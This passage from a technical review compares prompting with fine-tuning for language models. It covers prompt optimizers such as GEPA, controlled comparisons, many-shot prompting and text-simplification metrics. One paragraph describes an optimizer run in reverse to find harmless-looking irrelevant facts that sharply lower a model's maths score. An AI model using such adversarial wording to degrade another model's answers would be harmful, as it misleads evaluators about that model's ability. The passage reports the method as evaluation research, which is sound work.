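This is weaker evidence for prompting than it looks. Sahler and Jentzsch tried many prompts and chose the best one using the same 480 answers that produced its final score, so that score is probably too high. A prompt with six demonstrations by a different writer, for a different question and in a different order, scored only 0.645. That drop is more than three times the few-shot prompt's lead over fine-tuning. Sahler and Jentzsch suspect the fine-tuned model had too little varied training data. Their result therefore mainly supports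 prompting for open-ended writing when only about 100 examples are available.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Both studies used prompts that people had written. In automatic prompt optimization, a language model revises the prompt based on the mistakes it led to. The simple method in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) runs a prompt on training examples, then gives a model the prompt and the wrong answers and has it write revised versions. It keeps the version that does best on separate validation examples, and runs this loop up to three times.

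Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a more elaborate optimizer, which works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a short starting prompt, a scoring function, and two sets of examples, one for feedback and one for validation.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and runs it on three feedback examples.
3. The scoring function returns a number and, where possible, a written comment, such as an error message or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
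4. A language model reads the prompt, the outputs and the comments, and writes a new prompt. Its own instructions tell it to include any specialist facts about the task and any strategy that worked.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples. If the score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on the validation set and adds it to the pool.
6. The process repeats from step 2 until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

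The choice in step 2 has a large effect. Always revising the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck after one good idea. GEPA instead chooses among prompts that are the best on at least one validation example, excluding any prompt that another matches on every example and beats on at least one. Suppose prompt A solves eight of ten examples and prompt B solves five, including one that A gets wrong. GEPA can still choose B, because it may contain a useful rule that A lacks. On four tasks, this method raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, an open model, by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1.

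In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks, a model had to rewrite a user's private request so that an outside model could help without learning who the user was. The two-sentence starting prompt scored 82.3 out of 100. A revised prompt with instructions to generalize or omit names, dates, places and web addresses scored 91.0. A later version added advice on specific cases, such as replacing a course code with a general description, and scored 94.4. On separate test examples, GEPA's final prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 94.5, up from 78.6 for the starting prompt.

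Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 on six tasks before optimization, 54.9 with GEPA and 48.9 with GRPO. GEPA scored higher on every task except AIME, a mathematics competition, where it scored 32.0 and GRPO scored 38.0. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 trial runs per task, while GRPO used 24,000.

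However, GRPO may have needed a longer training run. It gained only one point on one question-answering task and lost one on following instructions, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of trial runs. GEPA also learned from the written comments, while GRPO had only the scores. The study did not include ordinary fine-tuning on input-output pairs.

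Optimizing a prompt also gives up part of the advantage that Brown and colleagues claimed for prompting, that it needs little task-specific data. GEPA had 150 feedback examples and 300 validation examples on three of its six tasks. That is several times the 20 to 70 examples that T-Few needed for fine-tuning, although T-Few's tasks were simpler.

Optimization doesn't help everywhere, and Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer an explanation. Suppose an optimizer tries N prompts on one question and samples M answers with each. If prompt n gives the right answer with probability pₙ, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, the expected variance of the measured scores is

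((N − 1) ÷ N²) × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) ÷ M + (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise from random sampling, and the second reflects real differences between prompts. For two prompts with success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and two answers each, the noise is 0.06 and the real difference is only 0.01, so the optimizer will often pick the worse prompt. With 128 answers each, the noise falls to about 0.001.

Gao and colleagues measured both terms with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The differences between prompts were large on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about its output, but on AIME they were smaller than the noise. Gao and colleagues' own optimizer and GEPA both improved the model's IFBench score, but neither improved its AIME score. Adding more AIME problems made the differences harder to detect, because a prompt that helped on one problem could hurt on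 another.

Their solution, p1, keeps only the few questions on which the choice of prompt matters most. With just two AIME problems, it produced a prompt that improved results on several other reasoning benchmarks and also helped a larger Qwen3 model. *APEX* (2026), which presents another optimizer, also starts from the claim that earlier methods neglected the choice of data.

These results fit the view that prompts mostly select skills a model already has. A better prompt can easily specify the form of an answer, but it is less likely to make the model good at hard mathematics.

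### How developers adapt current models

Most developers of AI agents seem to rely on prompting. (An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often with tools.) For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or in pilot trials. Fourteen teams used existing models without further training. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for certain customers, and one used reinforcement learning.

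Two teams said existing models already met their needs. Others said further training took a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Speed was one reason to train anyway, since three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had adapted their model's weights.

In a wider survey by the same researchers, 79% of deployed systems had prompts that people wrote by hand or drafted with a language model's help, and only 9% used a prompt optimizer. These percentages are rough because the data are from 2025 and came partly through the researchers' professional networks. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, so their choices are better evidence about cost and convenience than about which method scores higher.

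Fine-tuning has since become harder to get for some of the leading models. In a 2025 report, OpenAI called it "the tailored option" for businesses, according to Tessl, a software company. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, according to an update to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company email that a user posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

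This doesn't show that prompting works better, since OpenAI may just want to save money. Fine-tuning also remains available for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, for which Together AI advertises a training service (*Together Post-Training*). But most outside researchers will soon be able to test OpenAI's models only by prompting them. A prompted score is also more relevant if the test is meant to show what customers will get from these models.

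### Wording, cost and instruction tuning

One objection to prompting is that small changes in wording can sharply lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse, to search for harmless-looking text that would do so. GPT-5 Mini solved 76% of AIME problems with a plain prompt, but only 10% when the prompt also contained a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils. Most of its responses to the altered prompt ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Anyone who saw only the second score would have wrongly concluded that the model was poor at mathematics. Ordinary changes in wording should affect scores much less, because the researchers searched for the worst wording they could find.

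Optimization can find a better prompt, but the result may suit only one model. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested prompts on grammatical error correction, using F0.5, a score that penalizes wrong corrections more than missed ones. An optimized prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score from 50.7 to 52.3, but a prompt optimized for Gemini lowered it to 23.6, largely because Qwen3-8B then missed many more errors. GEPA's prompts transferred better. The ones it wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, not far below the 65.2 reached with prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that tests with unoptimized prompts can mislead, and notes that models differ in which formatting works best for them.

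The cost of long prompts is a smaller problem than it was for GPT-3. About half of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey had prompts of under 500 tokens, though a few exceeded 10,000. According to ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, which tracks the company's prices, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens in August 2026, or $0.50 per million for tokens the system had already processed and stored. A 10,000-token prompt would cost 5 cents the first time and half a cent on each reuse. A small fine-tuned model can still be far cheaper at high volume.

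The objection that instruction tuning is itself fine-tuning is harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that good summaries in the instruction-tuning data may partly explain why Instruct Davinci did so well. If so, it beat Pegasus partly because one kind of fine-tuning worked better than another. Users of such a model can avoid collecting task data only because its developer has already collected it.

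However, the ratings suggest that the base model could already summarize quite well. On CNN/DM, five demonstrations raised GPT-3's relevance from 3.50 to 4.34 and its faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99, with no change to its weights. Instruct Davinci scored 4.60 and 0.99 with an instruction alone. On this dataset, at least, much of the effect of instruction tuning was to make the model summarize when asked.

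## What happens when model and data are held equal

Most of the results so far compare prompting and fine-tuning with different models, different amounts of data, or both. A fair test would use the same model, the same examples and about the same effort for both methods. Few studies come close to meeting all three conditions, and in those that do, which method does better depends on what the test measures.

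### Common inequalities

The most obvious problem is model size. A small tuned model is often compared with a much larger prompted one, as T-Few was with GPT-3. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a paper on asking users clarifying questions, still uses this design. It compares small LoRA-tuned models with seven prompted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that had no training on the task.

The data can differ even when the model is the same. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score for grading essays from 0.222 to 0.353, but the prompted version had only instructions, with no examples. Part of the gain may therefore come from having examples at all. Data quality matters too, since Pegasus and BRIO did worse than prompted models after training on faulty reference summaries.

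The effort put into each method is harder to equalize. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that some studies favouring prompting had fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the training data. Many studies favouring fine-tuning had used different model sizes or unequal numbers of examples for the two methods.

A prompt can also depend on far more data than it contains. If a researcher tries twelve prompts on hundreds of labelled examples and reports the best one, the result is not truly few-shot. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much choosing a prompt with these extra examples helps. They gave nine models, including GPT-3, five examples for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces. For each kind, they tried to pick the best of about twelve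 candidate prompts using only the five examples.

One method for choosing a prompt was cross-validation. Given five examples, it puts four in the prompt, measures how much probability the model gives to the fifth example's answer, and repeats this with each example left out in turn. The prompts it chose scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower than the prompts that did best on held-out data, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Using up to 40 examples to choose the prompt did not clearly help.

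Fine-tuning also benefits from hidden data. Perez and his colleagues tested ADAPET, a fine-tuning method that trains on 32 examples, with 16 combinations of settings. The best combination, chosen on held-out data, averaged 77.2 on the SuperGLUE tasks. Settings chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples averaged 73.0, slightly worse than settings picked at random (73.9). They recommend counting every example that influenced any decision, including the wording of the prompt. By that standard, many published few-shot scores for both methods are too high.

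Another model's knowledge can also act as hidden data. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), large models edited a small model's weights using 16 example pairs. When the large models could add their own knowledge of the task, their edits matched fine-tuning on those pairs, but fine-tuning with the same additions also matched the edits. Without the additions, GPT-6 Astra fell five to seven points behind fine-tuning, while Gemini 4 Argon stayed within three points of it.

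### Sixteen examples each

Some earlier studies had found that fine-tuned models do worse than prompted ones on data unlike their training data. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, suspected that the cause was model size. Most of these studies prompted very large models such as GPT-3 and fine-tuned much smaller ones such as RoBERTa-large, which has one five-hundredth as many parameters. One study also gave the fine-tuned models a full training set and GPT-3 only a few demonstrations.

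Their own experiment used OPT, a family of base models that all trained on the same text, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using two datasets called RTE and MNLI. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers drew 16 labelled examples at random.
2. They put all 16 in a prompt as demonstrations. Separately, they fine-tuned the same model on the same 16, for 40 passes. Both versions answered "Yes" or "No".
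3. Both versions took the dataset's ordinary test and then a challenge test, HANS.
4. The researchers repeated all this with ten different draws of examples.

HANS tests whether models rely on shared words to decide if one sentence follows from another. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" contains every word of "The lawyer thanked the judge", but doesn't imply it. A model that answers "Yes" whenever the words overlap gets half the HANS items right, the same as guessing.

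The old finding did not hold up. At the same size, fine-tuned models did about as well on HANS as prompted ones, or better. Fine-tuning led by at most 3 points for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and by 8 to 12 points for the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The leads were larger at those two sizes partly because prompting worked badly there. When prompted with demonstrations from MNLI, only the 30-billion-parameter model did clearly better than guessing on HANS, and only in four of its ten runs.

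The result for the largest model depends on how the fine-tuned checkpoint is chosen. Checkpoints are versions of the weights saved during training. Mosbach and colleagues tried choosing one by accuracy on the ordinary test and by accuracy on HANS itself. The table shows fine-tuning's lead over prompting at 30 billion parameters, in percentage points. A negative number means that prompting did better.

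| Examples from | Tested on | Checkpoint chosen on ordinary test | Checkpoint chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | RTE | +1 | −2 |
| RTE | HANS | −2 | +6 |
| MNLI | MNLI | −6 | −10 |
| MNLI | HANS | 0 | +10 |

Prompting and fine-tuning roughly tie on HANS under the first rule, while fine-tuning clearly wins under the second. But the second rule uses labelled HANS items, which are the kind of hidden data that Perez and colleagues warned about. In a separate test with 128 training examples, Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 such items were enough to identify the good checkpoints. The models in the table trained on only 16 examples, though, so 50 more would be about three times their training data. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting at this size on both ordinary and challenge tests. However, prompting does better in their figures for MNLI's ordinary test,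 so "roughly equal" is a better summary.

Both methods were also unstable. With 16 MNLI demonstrations, the largest model averaged 56.7% on HANS but scored 72.3% with its best draw of examples. A study that used a single draw could have favoured either method by luck. The third dataset, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, did not show which method was better, because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

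Pythia, a second family of base models, gave similar results on RTE. Training larger models on more examples also improved their accuracy on HANS. OPT's prompt limit was too low for a matching test, since even 32 RTE examples exceeded it.

### Learning an artificial language

Another drawback of natural-language datasets is that a model may have seen them in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by inventing languages. In one, the "words" are short runs of digits such as 9 8 7 or 6 4 5, and rules determine how they combine into longer strings. The models received example strings, either in the prompt or as training data, with no instructions. The study covered 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

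Ghosh and colleagues checked whether each model gave correct strings a lower loss than strings with a single error. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. They did not compare the loss directly because fine-tuning on correct strings also lowers the loss on incorrect ones, so a low loss doesn't prove that a model has learned the rules.

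Every fine-tuned model eventually exceeded 0.99, typically within about 512 examples. Prompted models varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the Qwen family averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 family only 0.59, while the older Llama 2 family reached 0.77. Fine-tuning was better for most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Prompting came close to fine-tuning for three models of about 7 billion parameters. It did worst when the language used tokens that had barely occurred in pretraining.

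The lead disappeared when the researchers changed the language's rules. They tested models that had learned the original language on strings from five variants, each further from it than the last. The two methods performed about equally, and did well only on the nearest variant. On MNLI, though, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalized better, as Mosbach and colleagues had.

This comparison is the most careful because it used the best number of training passes for each fine-tuned model and the best number of repetitions for each prompt. But the languages were entirely new, so the experiment measured how well models learn a skill. It is weaker evidence about how to get a model to use a skill it already has, such as rewriting English.

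### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Facts behave differently from patterns. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", a failure known as the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both by fine-tuning and by putting the documents containing them in the prompt (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025).

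One dataset contained descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as the name Daphne Barrington followed by the title of a film she had directed. In the test, the model saw the description and had to choose among four names. With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini was right almost every time, while the fine-tuned version scored close to zero.

Fine-tuning on a name followed by a description teaches the model to predict the description from the name, but the loss doesn't reward predicting the name from the description. The fine-tuned model scored far below chance because the training data also contained other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model always chose one of those names. In a prompt, the model can look at the whole sentence when it reads the question, so the order matters much less.

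Prompting was also clearly better at deductions, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning still did better than chance.

The gap was smaller in a richer dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects with invented words. Fine-tuning got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the data implied the same answer. Neither method did well when the documents stated only one fact about a category.

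Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to use prompting to improve the training data. They asked a language model to write out what follows from each sentence, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". They then put the full dataset in a prompt and asked for conclusions that linked one document to the others. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and often better elsewhere. The inferences drew on information already in the documents that ordinary fine-tuning had not made usable.

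The remedy has limits. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models trained on single facts learned to recall them almost perfectly but stayed at chance on questions that combined two or three. Adding two-step questions to the fine-tuning data barely helped. The paper attributes the failure to what the models saw in pretraining, which later fine-tuning did not make up for.

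Such failures also don't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a fine-tuned model could give a fact in response to one form of request but not another. Fine-tuned models can therefore have an elicitation gap too.

Lampinen and colleagues' results call for caution for two main reasons. They tested only Gemini models, and a smaller one, Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including deductions. The invented words may also have hurt prompting, since accuracy with the dataset in the prompt fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

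### Hundreds of demonstrations

Models with longer context windows can read far more text, which makes it possible to compare many-shot prompting with fine-tuning on ordinary datasets. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Rishabh Agarwal and others, reported that hundreds of demonstrations substantially improved Gemini 1.5's performance on classification and generation.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues added the comparison with fine-tuning in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024). They used versions of Llama-2-7B and five classification datasets with 6 to 151 possible labels. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points in the version with the longest context window.

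With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA fine-tuning, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up. Full fine-tuning got the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in a prompt. On the dataset with 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

This comparison may understate how well fine-tuning works, because Bertsch and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a classifier. They initialized the classifier with the original layer's values for the first token of each label, but it still needed training. They think this is probably why fine-tuning did worst on the datasets with the most labels. Mosbach and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on 16 examples works better when the model answers in ordinary words than when it uses a classifier, though their classifier started from random values.

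Further experiments suggest that the model uses a long prompt mainly to look up relevant examples. Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention so that each demonstration could attend only to others nearby, while the test question could still attend to them all. On a dataset of banking queries, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. The restriction should have hurt more if the model had been inferring a general rule from all the demonstrations together. On the same dataset, choosing demonstrations that resembled the question, rather than at random, added 51.5 points with one demonstration but only 4.9 with 1,500, presumably because a large random set already contains similar ones.

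More demonstrations don't always help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 levelled off early on the 151-label dataset. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), a paper on reasoning problems, replacing random demonstrations with longer ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. As the prompts grew, accuracy improved at first but eventually fell below its level with no demonstrations.

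A large training set can also improve prompting without a long prompt. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used training data to build a decision tree in which the model's answer to each prompt determines the next prompt. With GPT-2 Large, this method beat fine-tuning on 5 of 10 classification tasks, but it needed several model calls per question, and the fine-tuning scores came from another paper.

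The table compares the four studies that come closest to a fair test.

| Study | Same for both methods | Still unequal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | OPT model of each size; 16 examples | Some results used challenge-test data to choose checkpoints | Roughly equal overall, with large variation |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Base model; example strings; best number of passes or repetitions | Computation | Fine-tuning better on the language it learned; equal on altered versions |
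| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash; source documents | Prompts held only an eighth of the largest datasets | Prompting better on reversals and deductions, unless the training data included inferences |
| Bertsch and colleagues | Llama-2-7B family; labelled examples | Fine-tuning used a new classifier; long prompts needed long-context versions | Prompting better with few examples; full fine-tuning usually best with many more |

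### When each method has the advantage

If a model already has the knowledge and only needs to learn the format, a few demonstrations are usually enough. In *Weight-Space Programming*, a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters was asked for capital cities. It scored 2.7% with no examples, 60.2% with one, 92.4% with two and 96.7% with four, and did no better with 32. The model evidently knew the capitals from the start, and fine-tuning could have added very little.

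Fine-tuning tends to overtake prompting as the amount of data grows. According to *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), two-class tasks gain little from more than 16 to 32 demonstrations, though tasks with more classes need more. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), prompting with three demonstrations matched fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, but prompting got sharply worse beyond 900 demonstrations while fine-tuning kept improving. The crossover point varies. Mosbach and colleagues' base models were poor at learning from prompts, so 16 examples were enough for fine-tuning to compete with prompting. A more capable model would probably need many more.

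Neither method is consistently better on inputs far from the training data. Fine-tuned models were no worse than prompted ones on HANS or on altered artificial languages, so there is little support for the general claim that fine-tuning makes models brittle. Prompting has a clear advantage when the test requires using a known fact in a new direction or combination.

If new knowledge fits in the prompt, prompting is usually the safer choice with a capable model. Otherwise, a search system has to find the right passage first, and it may fail to. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested models on facts they did not already have. Writing the facts into the weights gave 82% correct answers for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 90% for a 4-billion-parameter one, better than any of the search methods. Adding search to this raised the larger model's score to 92% but lowered the smaller one's, because irrelevant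 passages led to wrong answers.

Simplifying a sentence requires little new knowledge, since any capable model has already learned plenty of easy words. Good demonstrations should therefore be enough for most of the task, and fine-tuning should help mainly with the conventions of a particular dataset. If a prompted model returns its input unchanged, the prompt is a more likely cause than a lack of ability.

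## Copying in text simplification and the scores that reward it

The claim that prompted models copy their inputs comes mainly from text simplification. It is hard to judge without knowing how researchers score simplifications, because an unchanged sentence does very badly on one common score and better than human-written simplifications on another.

### SARI

SARI is the standard score for simplification. It compares an output with the source and one or more references, and gives credit for words that the output added, kept or deleted if a reference did the same.

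For added and kept words, SARI combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the output's choices that the reference also made, and recall is the share of the reference's choices that the output also made. Their combination is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For deleted words, the original version uses precision alone, according to the code page of Wei Xu, one of SARI's creators. The score is the average of the three parts:

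SARI = (F1 for added words + F1 for kept words + precision for deleted words) ÷ 3

Suppose the source is "the physician administered the drug" and the reference is "the doctor gave the drug". To keep the sums short, count each distinct word once, and give 0 to any part with nothing to count. An unchanged copy then scores 0.22:

1. The copy adds no words, while the reference adds "doctor" and "gave". This part scores 0.
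2. The copy keeps "the", "physician", "administered" and "drug", while the reference keeps only "the" and "drug". Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2, so F1 is 0.67.
3. The copy deletes nothing, which scores 0.
4. SARI is (0 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.22.

Changing one word, to give "the doctor administered the drug", raises the score to 0.82:

1. The output adds "doctor", one of the reference's two new words. Precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67.
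2. It keeps "the", "administered" and "drug", and the reference keeps two of these. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/2, so F1 is 0.80.
3. It deletes "physician", as the reference does. Precision is 1.
4. SARI is (0.67 + 0.80 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.82.

Real implementations repeat the calculation for runs of two, three and four words and multiply the average by 100. Many papers, including *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023), describe using F1 for deletion as well. That would lower the second score to 0.71, because the output still contains "administered", which should have been deleted, but the copy would still score 0.22.

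The most important test set here, ASSET, has 359 Wikipedia sentences, each with ten simplifications written by crowd workers. Copying these sentences unchanged scores 20.7, according to both *MUSS* (2020), a paper on a fine-tuned simplification system of the same name, and *APIO* (Chernodub, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a paper on prompt optimization. The human simplifications average 44.9 when scored against one another.

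A copy's score depends on how much the reference writers changed. TurkCorpus uses the same sentences as ASSET, but its writers mostly replaced words, and a copy scores 26.3 there. A copy scores only 12.2 on Newsela, a set of news articles that professionals rewrote.

SARI therefore detects copies well, but it can score bad outputs too highly if they change something. In the example above, the fragment "the drug" keeps and deletes exactly the right words and scores 0.67. Cutting the last 20% of the words from every ASSET sentence raises the score from 20.7 to 29.9. *OasisSimp* (2026), which tested simplification in several languages, reports that the model Aya scored 35.2 in a language outside its training data, with 84.3 for deletion and just 0.3 for addition.

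Hofmann, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2025), in *THM@SimpleText 2025*, gave SARI a harsher test by asking models to make scientific sentences more complex. The results scored between 29 and 34, while the unchanged sentences scored 8 against one set of references and 12 against another. The best real attempt at simplification scored about 40, so text made harder to read got most of that score.

*ASSET* (2020), the paper that introduced the test set, found only weak correlations between SARI and human ratings. It warned that SARI may not suit simplifications that combine several kinds of edit.

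### BERTScore, LENS and FKGL

BERTScore measures how similar the output is in meaning to the references. A language model turns each token into a vector that reflects its context. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities, so "physician" gets partial credit where the reference has "doctor".

BERTScore doesn't use the source, so it cannot detect copying. A copy also tends to be close to the references. ASSET's writers typically changed only a few words, according to *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026), whose training procedure filtered out nearly identical pairs.

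*BLESS* (Kew, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 44 models, found that BERTScore rose on all three of its test sets as outputs became more similar to their sources, measured by counting single-character edits. ASSET's human simplifications scored 78.9 when compared with one another, while a model in Cohen and colleagues' study that copied 93% of the sentences scored 90.8.

LENS is a model that predicts human ratings of simplifications. To train it, Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) collected simplifications of 100 sentences from 24 systems, including human writers and a system that just copied the source. Five raters scored each simplification out of 100 for overall quality. LENS takes the source, the output and a reference as input, and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 is an average rating.

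The raters gave copies an average of 76.8, which put the copying system 13th out of 24. It ranked ahead of ACCESS, a fine-tuned system that scores 40.1 on SARI, nearly twice a copy's score. The copies' average rating is equivalent to about 54 on LENS's scale, so a middling LENS score for a copy matches the raters' judgment.

LENS also matches human ratings more often than the other scores do. On a newer set of harder sentences, it put about 67% of pairs of simplifications in the same order as the raters, compared with 57% for SARI and 56% for BERTScore. But the raters were English-speaking university students, who could presumably read the original sentences. A copy doesn't help someone who needs a simplification, so those readers might have rated copies much lower.

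FKGL, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

FKGL = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"The physician administered the drug" has 5 words and 10 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 10.0. "The doctor gave the drug" also has 5 words but only 6 syllables, so its grade level is 0.5, where lower means simpler. The formula uses neither the source text nor a reference simplification, so a string of short, unrelated words gets a very good score.

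### The Simplify-This experiment

In January 2026, Cohen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on nine encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. The models came from five families (BART, T5, Flan-T5, Pegasus and ProphetNet) and had between 139 and 783 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

Each model received the test sentences with eleven different prompts. The plainest was the word "Simplify:" followed by the sentence. One gave three demonstrations, and the others asked for things like common words, shorter sentences or a particular reading level.

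Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on WikiLarge-Clean, their filtered version of a set of 296,402 sentence pairs, mostly from Wikipedia and its Simple English edition. They removed pairs whose simplification was less than 40% or more than 95% as long as the source, and pairs whose two sentences used almost the same words. About 124,000 pairs remained, none of them copies.

The three test sets were ASSET, 300 medical texts from Med-EASi, and 2,178 sentences from OneStopEnglish, a collection of news articles that teachers rewrote for learners of English. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models generated text with beam search, which builds several candidates in parallel and returns the most probable one.

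BART-base gives the clearest result. With the plain prompt, it copied 93% of the ASSET sentences. After fine-tuning, it copied almost none.

| BART-base on ASSET | Copied | SARI | BERTScore | LENS | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 93% | 21.4 | 90.8 | 60.1 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 0% | 36.1 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 8.5 |

The prompted model's SARI is barely above the 20.7 of a pure copy, but it scores higher than the fine-tuned model on BERTScore and LENS. Judged by those two metrics alone, fine-tuning would seem to have made the model worse.

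Cohen and colleagues found versions of this pattern in several other models. They conclude that fine-tuning more reliably produces real simplifications, while prompting can raise similarity scores but tends to produce copies of the input.

They also ran a blind human evaluation. Thirteen raters each saw 20 source sentences, each with two simplifications, one from a fine-tuned model and one from the same model with a prompt. Of the 260 judgments, 46.9% favoured the fine-tuned output, 31.5% favoured the prompted one and 21.5% were ties. When ties are excluded, raters preferred the prompted output 40.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.7% to 47.0%.

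The researchers removed copied outputs before showing the pairs to the raters. The evaluation therefore favors fine-tuning for sentences that both versions changed, but it can't show whether people prefer a fine-tuned model's rewrite to a copy. Maddela and colleagues' raters sometimes preferred the copy. Fine-tuned BART-base scored below 50 on LENS, which suggests that the raters here might sometimes have preferred the copy too.

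The way prompted outputs were chosen may also have lowered their ratings. For each sentence, Cohen and colleagues showed raters the prompted output with the highest SARI, and nonsense sometimes scores high on SARI.

### What else could explain the copying

The results for all nine models on ASSET make it hard to blame prompting in general. In this table, the range covers all eleven prompts, and the prompted SARI is the highest score from any of them.

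| Model | Copied when prompted | Best prompted SARI | Copied when fine-tuned | Fine-tuned SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0–93% | 26.9 | 0% | 36.1 |
| BART-large | 0–92% | 31.6 | 1% | 38.0 |
| T5-base | 0–27% | 35.1 | 20% | 35.4 |
| T5-large | 0–1% | 36.2 | 22% | 35.4 |
| Flan-T5-base | 13–75% | 36.2 | 1% | 37.9 |
| Flan-T5-large | 22–67% | 36.3 | 2% | 37.9 |
| Pegasus-large | 0–86% | 26.4 | 24% | 35.7 |
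| Pegasus-xsum | 0–6% | 34.5 | 29% | 33.8 |
| ProphetNet | 0–22% | 37.8 | 11% | 38.0 |

BART copied the most. Of the 99 combinations of model and prompt, 29 copied more than half of the sentences, and 20 of those used BART. BART is not instruction-tuned, and it was pretrained to reconstruct damaged text, so returning the input is close to what it had learned to do.

The wording of the prompt made little difference to BART, which copied at least 69% of the sentences with ten of the eleven prompts. With the other prompt, which contained three demonstrations, it copied none, but its output was not useful, and BART-base's LENS score fell to 4.8. BART probably began reproducing the whole prompt and reached its limit of 64 output tokens before it got to the sentence to be simplified.

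Flan-T5 is a better test because it is instruction-tuned. With the prompts that scored best on SARI or LENS, it copied between 13% and 31% of the ASSET sentences. For the smaller version, the choice of prompt made a large difference. It copied 74% of the sentences when asked to apply "common simplification transformations", 70% when told to preserve all factual details, and 31% when asked for common words suitable for an intermediate learner. The 70% is understandable, since copying a sentence preserves all its details.

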